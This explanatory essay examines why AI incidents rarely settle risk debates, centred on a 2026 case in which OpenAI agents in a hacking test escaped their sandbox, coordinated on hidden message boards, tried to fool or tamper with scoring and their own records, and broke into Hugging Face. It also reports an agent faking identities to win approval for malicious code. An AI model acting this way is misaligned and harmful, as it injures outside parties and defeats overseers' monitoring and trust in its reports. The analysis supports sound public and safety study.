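# Why vivid AI failures rarely settle disagreements about AI risk

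## What would it take for an AI failure to settle an argument about risk?

AI risk is the possibility that AI will cause serious harm through misuse, through ordinary malfunction, or because capable systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. Informed people disagree enormously about how large the risk is. Some think advanced AI will probably kill everyone within about a decade. Others expect it to be more like electricity or the internet, a technology with large effects and real dangers that companies, courts and governments can learn to manage. The worst outcomes in dispute haven't happened, so people on every side look for clues in the failures of present systems. Many of those failures now involve AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models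 and datasets, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing their hacking ability.

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, recalled that the incident looked at first like a case "that could end the debate with skeptics". Three months later, Higgins was arguing that the alarm had been a mistake. There were at least three debates that people might have expected the incident to end.

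### What happened, how large the risk is, and what to do

An incident could settle what happened, including which systems did what, who noticed and which safeguards failed. Or it could settle how large the risk from future AI is, or what people should do, such as improving computer security, adopting new liability rules, or imposing a slowdown or a ban. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the next, and the July incident illustrates why they shouldn't.

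Nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from a few sources. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list OpenAI's technical report, a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, a Hugging Face blog post and a conference talk by OpenAI's security researchers. People who disagree about the incident are therefore mostly using the same evidence. The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, read OpenAI's report and found "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had covered the same report three days earlier. He then covered the METR and Redwood report in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calling its contents "exactly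 what has been predicted" by people who worry about AI, and more so than he had thought possible. Both men agree that the agents escaped their test environment and took over machines at another company. Horatau recounts this himself and says it reads like a thriller, then explains why a security engineer finds it boring.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". (Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend.) This change followed an investigation, so more facts can shift an interpretation. But a conclusion about why these agents misbehaved does not settle what much more capable ones will do.

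People who agree about the risk don't always agree about what to do either. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, both fear that AI could kill everyone. When Coxon got in touch just before resigning, Soares advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Coxon quit anyway, and Soares later said he was very glad. More importantly, people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is about to arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reported that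 they were drafting a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought shared policies more important than shared beliefs. An incident might therefore settle a disagreement about policy without settling the one about risk.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

Some common terms for AI failures already contain a judgement. An incident is an event in which an AI system did, or nearly did, something harmful that its operators did not intend. Investigators can often establish from logs and interviews that an incident occurred. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, so calling an event a near miss requires evidence about something that never happened. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the immediate consequences of the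 July breach were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A reader who doubts that anyone would run such agents near a power grid, or who thinks the grid's defences would have held, can accept every fact about the breach and still not consider it a near miss.

A warning shot is an incident that people take as a sign of much worse to come. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", based on the reaction to a chatbot about a year and a half earlier. Microsoft had added the chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users came to know it by its internal name, Sydney. In some conversations it threatened users with death or a report to the police. It could do neither, and many people found it adorable, made memes about it and set its outbursts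 to music. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, treated the threats as a bug to patch.

Gwern argues that a warning shot does little damage, since otherwise people would simply call it a disaster. Observers therefore have to infer the danger, and what they infer depends on what they already expect of AI. When a small child coldly threatens to kill someone, adults laugh because they know that almost all children grow up into ordinary moral people. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI systems, so Sydney looks like an early symptom to people who expect AI to grow more dangerous and like a glitch to people who don't. Gwern therefore considers it circular to say "I will worry once there is a warning shot", because the speaker will only count an event as a warning shot if it worries them.

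Near misses divide people in the same way. Some conclude that disaster came close and the system needs fixing, while others conclude that the danger was never as great as people said, because nothing happened. Gwern's example is the Cold War, in which commanders several times almost ordered nuclear attacks. Some people think the world was terrifyingly lucky, and others take the same history as proof that the safeguards worked. In industry, the second response has proved dangerous. When a fault causes no harm, workers come to treat it as normal, and investigators of a later explosion find a long series of warning signs that were ignored.

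Gwern also predicted that there would be no AI warning shots at all, which has proved a poor forecast of what people would say. Booth reported within days that many were calling the July incident a warning shot, and OpenAI used the term too, according to the headline of Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026). Gioino reported that Soares even took some hope from the incident, since the public could now see some of what he had been arguing and nobody seems to have come to lasting harm. The logical point still holds, though, because people who agree on the label can have quite different dangers in mind, and a company can say "warning shot" without accepting Soares's odds.

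### Four views of AI risk in 2026

The loss-of-control view is that increasingly capable AI may pursue unintended aims that people cannot correct, possibly with catastrophic results. Its best-known advocates are Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence made with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. He likens his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure he would lose but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. Others who hold the view are less certain how it will end. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon complained that "we don't yet know how to safely control them" and may not find out in time.

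Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. On this view AI is a powerful but controllable technology whose specific risks institutions can manage. "Normal" technologies can be as important as electricity and the internet. The central claim is that a long chain of steps lies between a gain in AI capability and an effect on society, and that people can intervene at each step. In 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control, even without solving alignment, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 they had admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while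 a company is still developing and testing a model. They now think control will keep pace with capability only if companies and governments invest in it. They kept the general framework, partly because the AI agents' misbehaviour in the loss-of-control incidents had become public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

Many computer security specialists hold the security-failure view, that recent AI incidents mainly show companies neglecting ordinary computer security. Horatau points out that engineers have had trouble with sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they run untrusted software, for over thirty years. Good designers now assume that something will eventually get out, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau says OpenAI did not do this. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at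 the University of Surrey, was also unimpressed by talk of rebellion. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said of the agent, which had found a way to cheat, in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The corporate-responsibility view is that talk of autonomous or "rogue" AI excuses the companies responsible and advertises their products. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's legal defence for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry who wants OpenAI's management replaced, agrees. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) writes that the "so-called rogue agents" do what their makers programmed them to do. Higgins focuses on the advertising,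 and thinks observers who marvelled at the agents had fallen for a story about powerful AI that the industry itself promotes.

A person can hold several of these views at once. Horatau describes a lapse, and Nguyen and colleagues ask who should answer for it, so their positions are compatible. Both also fit the normal-technology view, since Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were poor and want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. The loss-of-control view is compatible with negligence too, because a careless company can train a misaligned agent, and anyone who fears future AI has a special reason to object to that carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the July agents were beyond control, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have stopped them. Soares could accept both claims and keep his main argument,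 because it concerns systems far more capable than these.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Woodward said that the agent cheated but denied that it had gone rogue. However, an agent that cheats in ways its developers did not want is misaligned by the ordinary definition, which requires neither malice nor rebellion. The substantive disagreement is between the loss-of-control and normal-technology views, over whether people will still be able to correct AI systems as those systems improve. To settle the argument about risk, an incident would have to bear on that question.

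### How much an incident should change a belief

Probability theory has a standard way to express how strongly a piece of evidence bears on such a question. Odds compare the chance that one hypothesis is true with the chance that its rival is. Someone who gives the loss-of-control view a 20% chance and the normal-technology view the other 80%, ignoring every further possibility for simplicity, has odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then states:

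new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Suppose the evidence is that, in the course of a year, some company's agents break out of a test and attack an outsider. If this person thinks such a break-out 80% likely on either view, the ratio is 80 divided by 80, which is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 4 and the probability stays at 20%, however dramatic the break-out was. If the person instead thinks it 80% likely on the loss-of-control view and only 20% likely on the normal-technology view, the ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 4, and the probability rises to 50%. (Which of these figures is right depends in turn on background beliefs, for instance about how careful AI companies usually are.)

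The rule also shows roughly how strong the evidence would have to be to settle the matter. A firmer sceptic, who starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99), ends up just under 4% after evidence with a ratio of 4. To bring that sceptic even to 50%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as probable on one view as on the other. It is hard to think of a single failure of present-day AI for which both sides would accept a ratio that high.

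What happened in July 2026 shows how a startling event can fail to settle an argument about risk. Mowshowitz said it matched what people worried about AI had predicted. Marcus, who blames a greedy company and an idle government, called it "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about". If both really expected something like it, the fact that it happened does little to show which of them is right, although particular details still might.

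How alarming an event feels is therefore different from how well it separates two hypotheses. If both camps gave an event a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year, it would astonish everyone, but its likelihood ratio would be 1. By comparison, a log file might show that agents chose to break in even though they had an easy, legitimate way to finish their task. That finding would probably not make the news, but if it were 40% likely on one view and 10% likely on the other, its likelihood ratio would be 4.

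## How did rival camps read the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

### What happened, from May to August

OpenAI was measuring its models with a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, the "flag", from inside the program. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way, according to the METR and Redwood Research report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how well the models could hack, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

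In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on an internal service they all used. One agent that lacked a file it needed wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent doing so. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

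A day later the agents had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. Most of them stopped early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

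Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and did not know whose. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and publicly announced the incident on July 21. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI added that the message boards dated back to May and that agents had continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. OpenAI's technical report and the one by METR and Redwood appeared in the last week of August, after more than a month of argument about what the incident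 meant.

### The case that the agents were misaligned

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), published two days after OpenAI's announcement, described "a told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of catastrophe. Soares said that people should "take this as a warning shot to not make them smarter". He thought this would require cooperation between countries, including the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called the incident a "wake-up call". He expected more autonomous cyberattacks if AI development continued on its present course, and wanted governments and companies to prevent them instead of cleaning up afterwards.

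The fullest argument of this kind in July was *The Hugging Face Incident*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. He began with the points against his own view. The agents were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking. OpenAI had removed some guardrails and may have botched the test environment. AI systems had been cheating on tests for years, so another case was not much of a surprise.

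Alexander still thought the incident was a case of misalignment. People who played it down said that the AI was only doing what it was told, namely getting the answer. He replied that misalignment was always going to look like that. In the best-known thought experiment about it, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible does what it was told, and kills everyone by turning the whole world into paperclips. Many people came to think chatbots had made the story obsolete, since a chatbot imitates human text and doesn't seem to pursue goals. *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, had argued that the danger would return. Companies would want models that could complete long tasks, so they would train them by rewarding success, and the training would give the models goals built around success. An agent that hacks a stranger's servers to do well on a test fits that account closely.

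Alexander also cited a case at Anthropic a few months earlier. A model called Claude Mythos had come across the answers to a test it was taking, while researchers happened to be using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The text showed the model working out how to hide what it had done. Alexander took this as proof that an AI can know it is breaking the rules and do so anyway. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, gave a milder version of the same diagnosis, telling Scientific American that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident "shows the problem of misspecified goals".

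The argument is strong on what kind of failure this was, because it rests on a mechanism people had described beforehand, but it is much weaker on whether such goals will grow into something people can't correct. Alexander acknowledged this gap, borrowing a distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He wanted to know whether the agents would have deceived Hugging Face's staff if that had been easier, and whether a smarter model would have hidden the evidence or resisted being switched off.

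A separate incident partly answers the question about deception. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Glyn Moody, September 2026) describes how, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real person to approve malicious code for a public software project.

### The case that OpenAI failed to contain them

Security specialists mostly looked first at the test environment. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at Cambridge, said in a BBC report carried by Hiru News that "it looks like OpenAI didn't make a secure enough sandbox". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that one of the connections OpenAI had given its agents was "entirely unnecessary". Researchers who studied Hugging Face's account of the attack found the methods old and the intruders noisy, according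 to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. A writer for WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, attended OpenAI's Black Hat talk and concluded that "this was a human failing to control the AI agents involved".

The best argument for this view is that, whatever the agents were trying to do, they could harm Hugging Face only because several protections failed one after another, and each was OpenAI's responsibility. The company's own chronology supports this better than anything the critics knew in July. Staff saw agents on the internet in May, saw the message board in June, and found in early July that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the safeguards on its public products, which weren't running during the test, would have detected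 the behaviour as unsafe. The Stack adds, citing the Financial Times, that someone had warned OpenAI that its way of training models could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

Barry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and test results had already led the group to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this one. An observer who had followed those results could therefore learn little about AI's abilities from the attack, and would naturally focus on the new fact that a company had let it happen.

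The August reports contradicted one popular version of the security reading, Woodward's claim that the agent was asked to do something and did it. The instructions told each agent to use only the flaw it had been given, and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was spreading, more than 90% joined it quickly, though at least one refused after describing the activity in its reasoning as malicious. Poor containment therefore explains how the agents got out, but not why they went against their instructions.

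The remaining dispute is over what better containment would achieve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. This claim is about future agents, so a security engineer could accept it and still think that OpenAI neglected the basics in 2026.

### The case that "rogue AI" is a convenient story

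Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, shares the engineers' view of the failure. In an interview published by the institute, she said OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She argued that talk of machines with their own intentions was "a convenient framing" because it relieves OpenAI of responsibility and makes its models seem powerful and unstoppable.

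John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out to Ortutay and colleagues that OpenAI was preparing to go public and needed money. In his view, the company has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, "which their investors read as a story of how powerful" they are. He saw no cause for panic, because the abilities that let a model attack computers also let it help defend them.

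Some people went further and called the incident a marketing stunt. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, saw this claim on social media and criticised it in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and had failed to notice for days. The police were also involved. Newton thought this would be a very odd way to advertise. The order of events also counts against the stunt theory, because Hugging Face published its account and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* recommends scepticism about such news and finds Newton oddly bothered by a handful of users. It still accepts that the breach happened, given the technical details Hugging Face had released, because "a good skeptic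 follows the evidence".

Khlaaf's charge is different, because a company can present a real disaster to its own advantage. The July announcement offers some support, since OpenAI wrote there of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. However, OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in it. Journalists supplied that word, including in headlines that attributed it to OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted in the announcement that the incident pointed to a need for better alignment, protections during tests and monitoring. Newton answered that a company can be fully responsible for its models without being fully in control of them. Khlaaf could agree with that and still want attention on the engineering that OpenAI skipped, whereas Newton wants it on what the models may do next.

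### Did the agents "want" anything?

The argument about framing sharpened at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned the two long reports into a story. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen inside OpenAI. He cast an agent that started the main message board as Philip of Macedon, and a longer-running one that took over its work as Alexander the Great. He described the agents as growing desperate, then giddy when they found each other.

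The essay spread widely, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called it "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of his objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better testing and sandboxes. But in his view the agents do not experience time, feel excitement, want things or die; they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Seth thought the human-like language would distract people from the lax precautions, lead them to misunderstand why the agents behaved as they did, and encourage campaigns for AI rights.

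Seth has a good case about feelings. Patel wrote that the hours agents had spent on impossible tasks "probably felt like" a week of banging their heads against a wall, but neither report contains evidence for that. In the transcripts, agents did call their group a collective and write exclamations such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", but a model trained on human writing can produce such phrases whether or not it feels anything.

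Words such as "assumed" and "figured out", which Seth also rejects, are harder to give up. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and the simplest explanation is that they had drawn a false conclusion about how their work would be scored. Someone could rephrase this in terms of text and probabilities, but the explanation would still need something that functions as a mistaken belief. OpenAI and the outside investigators both wrote that agents "reasoned" and "inferred". The comparison with code running downhill is also misleading, since no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. As Newton put it, the models were trained to achieve objectives and were going to ever greater lengths to do so.

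One detail supports the charge of distraction. Patel wrote that when the shared service crashed in July, OpenAI did not realise that agents had turned it into a secret communication network. But responders had already identified an improvised message board on June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that it existed or what it meant. Here the story of a hidden civilisation obscured a more ordinary failure, in which some employees noticed a problem that others never understood. Patel did include some human error, reporting that OpenAI had accidentally set agents impossible tasks and calling its grading method lazy.

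Moody dislikes human-like descriptions of AI as much as Seth does. He called "rogue" an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. Yet he took seriously both the investigators' findings and researchers' calls to slow down AI development. People can therefore reject such descriptions and still worry a great deal about AI.

The table compares what each group emphasised. The facts listed as discounted are those a group emphasised less. Most of these writers knew those facts, and some said so.

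| Camp | Fact it put first | What it discounted | What it already believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (Soares, Bengio, Alexander) | Agents attacked an outside company, which nobody had intended | Weak containment and limited harm | Training AI to succeed at tasks will produce unintended goals |
| Security failure (Neff, Keirstead, Woodward, Horatau) | Several protections failed, and staff let warnings pass | The agents' departure from their instructions | Untrusted software eventually gets past any single barrier |
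| Corporate responsibility (Khlaaf, Marcus) | OpenAI skipped basic precautions | The agents' planning and cooperation | AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful |
| Critics of human-like language (Seth, Marcus) | The agents are software | How well beliefs and aims explain what the agents did | Such software has no feelings or wishes |
| Normal technology (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Known methods of control would have stopped the attack | Misalignment as the main thing to fix | Institutions can manage specific AI risks one at a time |

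### The agents were not after the answers

In July nearly everyone relied on OpenAI's statement that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. Alexander and Newton both wrote that the agents were looking for the answer key. In late August that explanation turned out to be mostly wrong.

Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task. But the agents had read the published paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine the full record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to make cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the program they had to break into for an easier one, and others tried to alter their own records or interfere with the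 scoring. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because it might hold information about how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, adds that some agents had other reasons, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks.

The agents broke into another company because they wrongly expected a stricter scorer. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flag they already had.

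This changed the story greatly, but it did not force any camp to change its reading. People who worry about loss of control could regard the new motive as worse than the old one, because interfering with an evaluation is closer to escaping human oversight than copying answers is. They could also point to the investigators' finding that at least 20% of the agents in the sample had shown clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% had succeeded in making it show a false result somewhere, though only in small and obvious tests. This bears on Alexander's question about covering tracks. Security specialists could see further signs of a badly run test in the impossible tasks, the crude scorer and the tens of thousands of agents running side by side. People who had blamed OpenAI in July could blame it for all of this as well.

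The July readings survived easily because none of them had depended on the answer key. Alexander's reading required only an agent that pursued success in a way its makers didn't intend, and Khlaaf's required only a company that hadn't done the basics, so both fit either motive.

The terms of the most detailed independent study of the incident also left out each side's main question. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which the security specialists most wanted to know about. The study did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, both of which are central to Soares's fears.

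There is also reason for caution about its more dramatic passages. The investigators had six days and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about, and that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. They noticed no case of it misleading them on purpose, but could not rule this out.

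### People who changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, published a list of five things she had got wrong before the inquiry began, and Moody discussed it in Techdirt. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but found that 1,200 had formed large teams. She had heard that agents were leaving notes for each other and thought this might be a garbled account of something harmless, but the agents had several working message boards. She had also believed, like everyone else, that the agents wanted the answer key.

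Cotra's other two surprises were about behaviour that few people had discussed in July. The first was how far agents would go to help each other. Information about the scorer was hard to get, because an agent stops running once it submits its work. Some agents therefore rigged their submissions to send back clues that could only help others, though this risked failing their own tasks. When one of them hesitated over a similar experiment, another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the hesitant agent had no chance of a passing score anyway and that the result would save hundreds. The second surprise was the tampering with records. Cotra had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour before, and the team discovered these attempts only on its second-to-last day.

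In all five cases Cotra had expected something smaller or simpler than what she found, and she came away more worried. She estimated that the incident was more than halfway from the AI cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover might follow as the company handed more of its work to AI. She stressed that these were her personal opinions.

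The five corrections concern facts and are supported by good evidence. The estimate of "halfway" is much less certain. It assumes that the next jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could be as large as the last one, but some of the scale in July came from OpenAI's choice to run so many agents at once, some of them for days. Cotra also believed before she arrived that rapid progress could lead to a takeover. She kept that general view while revising her estimates of how severe the incident was and how soon worse might follow.

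Kapoor and Narayanan's revision is more unusual, because the incident counted against things they had published. In September they admitted that, besides trusting companies' precautions too much and neglecting dangers during testing, they had underplayed what they call jaggedness, meaning that AI improves much faster in some areas than in others. They had therefore underestimated how quickly it would get good at hacking. They now think agents may soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible, and that the evidence, though uncertain, justifies urgent action. They also disagreed with security specialists who regard the incident as an old problem with an old solution. They wrote that controlling more capable agents will need new research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies run themselves.

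They kept much of their earlier view and still consider such incidents primarily a security problem. They think the AI safety community treats rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves, assuming that an endless list of dangers will follow. They consider it more sensible to identify specific dangers and build defences against each. Cyberattack is now high on their list, which also includes biological and military risks. They would spend additional money on controlling agents from outside before spending it on alignment, which means giving agents better aims to begin with.

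This revision narrowed the dispute about what to do. Like the safety community, Kapoor and Narayanan want engineers and policymakers to act quickly against loss of control, and they credit that community with keeping up the pressure on companies. It probably did little to narrow the dispute about how dangerous AI is. Cotra, Kapoor and Narayanan all became more concerned, so their views may be about as far apart as before.

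The two sides drew opposite lessons from the traces the agents left. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's dangers to show themselves early enough for people to respond, count it in their favour that the agents were still "incompetent at hiding their traces". Cotra thinks the agents left so many because they were not trying to hide from people. The findings give her some support, since the tampering investigators saw was aimed at the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If she is right, later agents that did try to hide might leave much less to find, and Cotra doubts the next warning will be as clear. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that agents' having little inclination to deceive people is itself good news, but their argument also requires somebody to notice and respond in time. Parts of OpenAI had seen warning signs in May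 and June, and the public first heard of the attack from its victim, three days before OpenAI detected the activity behind it.

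## Do supporters and opponents of a technology learn opposite lessons from accidents?

The traces the agents left reassured Kapoor and Narayanan and worried Cotra. People had split in much the same way over nuclear technology decades earlier. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns: Do Accidents Make Us Safer?*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1991) reported three studies of how people respond when a technology breaks down without causing a catastrophe. Whether people thought such breakdowns made us safer depended heavily on what they had thought of the technology beforehand.

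### Plous's experiments

Psychologists use the term belief polarization when people's beliefs move in opposite directions after they see the same evidence. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) describes a study by Plous on nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Some participants thought deterrence made the United States safer, and others thought it made the country less safe. They all read the same article about a real incident in which a mistaken alert put the United States into a heightened state of readiness for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Officials realised within three minutes that it was a false alarm. Each group moved further towards the view it had started with. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes the same result for nuclear power. After reading identical descriptions of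 a real breakdown that ended safely, supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, while opponents became more certain that it wasn't.

Plous also asked participants whether the success of the safeguards or the occurrence of a breakdown mattered more for judging safety. People who chose the safeguards came to think deterrence was safer, and people who chose the breakdown came to think it was more dangerous. In their written comments, supporters mostly discussed safeguards and opponents mostly discussed breakdowns.

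Most participants had already heard of the three-minute alert, so they might have been repeating an opinion they formed years earlier. Plous therefore ran a version with near misses that were new to them, and the groups' views diverged again. The divergence was greatest among people with the strongest convictions and those who said they were most involved in the issue. Involvement seems to have made people easier to sway with a single anecdote.

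Researchers can measure polarization by asking people how their views have changed, or by recording their views before and after and comparing the two. Benoît and Dubra point out that several polarization experiments found people moving apart by the first method but not by the second. A person who says "this makes me even more opposed" may be expressing disapproval of what they have just read, and might give the same rating as before if asked for a number. Plous's studies are therefore weaker evidence about how far anyone's beliefs moved than about how people interpreted the breakdowns, since he asked people outright which fact counted for more.

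It is also unclear whether people's views of a technology determine which facts they emphasize, or the other way around. Plous thought that people start with a view they want to keep and settle on whichever fact supports it. Benoît and Dubra think the order could be the reverse. Suppose some people already believe, perhaps from school, that good safeguards make a system safe. They have heard about earlier false alarms and concluded that deterrence is fairly safe, so when they read about another one, they reasonably become a little more confident. Other people believe that a system that keeps breaking down is unsafe whatever its safeguards, and the same history has made them opponents, without either group needing to be protecting its existing view.

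Plous's findings about Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, are ambiguous in the same way. He found that opponents of nuclear energy were much more likely to think the accident was relevant to the United States, and took this as a sign of bias. But Benoît and Dubra (2016) reply in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who thought Chernobyl was relevant had good reason to become opponents, and people who thought Soviet reactors were too different had good reason to remain supporters. Either explanation would produce the same correlation. The version with unfamiliar incidents doesn't settle the question either, because those incidents were still near misses, and people could apply to them whatever they already believed about near misses.

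The pattern has turned up elsewhere. Pacific Standard's *We Are Remarkably Stubborn in Our Political Beliefs* describes an experiment in France in which people who cared little about the environment became more favourable to nuclear energy after being reminded of a nuclear plant accident.

### Why a near miss supports both readings

As Gwern observed of the Cold War, the same escape from disaster can look like luck or proof that the safeguards worked. People usually can't tell from the incident alone how to weigh the breakdown against the escape.

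The best-known case is the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979 but very little radiation got out. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, later inquiries supported both the critics of nuclear power, who were right that the staff were "inexcusably ill-trained and poorly supervised", and its advocates, who were right that the safeguards had confined the damage to the plant. President Carter asked Americans to consider the accident "with care and reason", while the campaigner Ralph Nader called it the beginning of the end for nuclear power in the United States.

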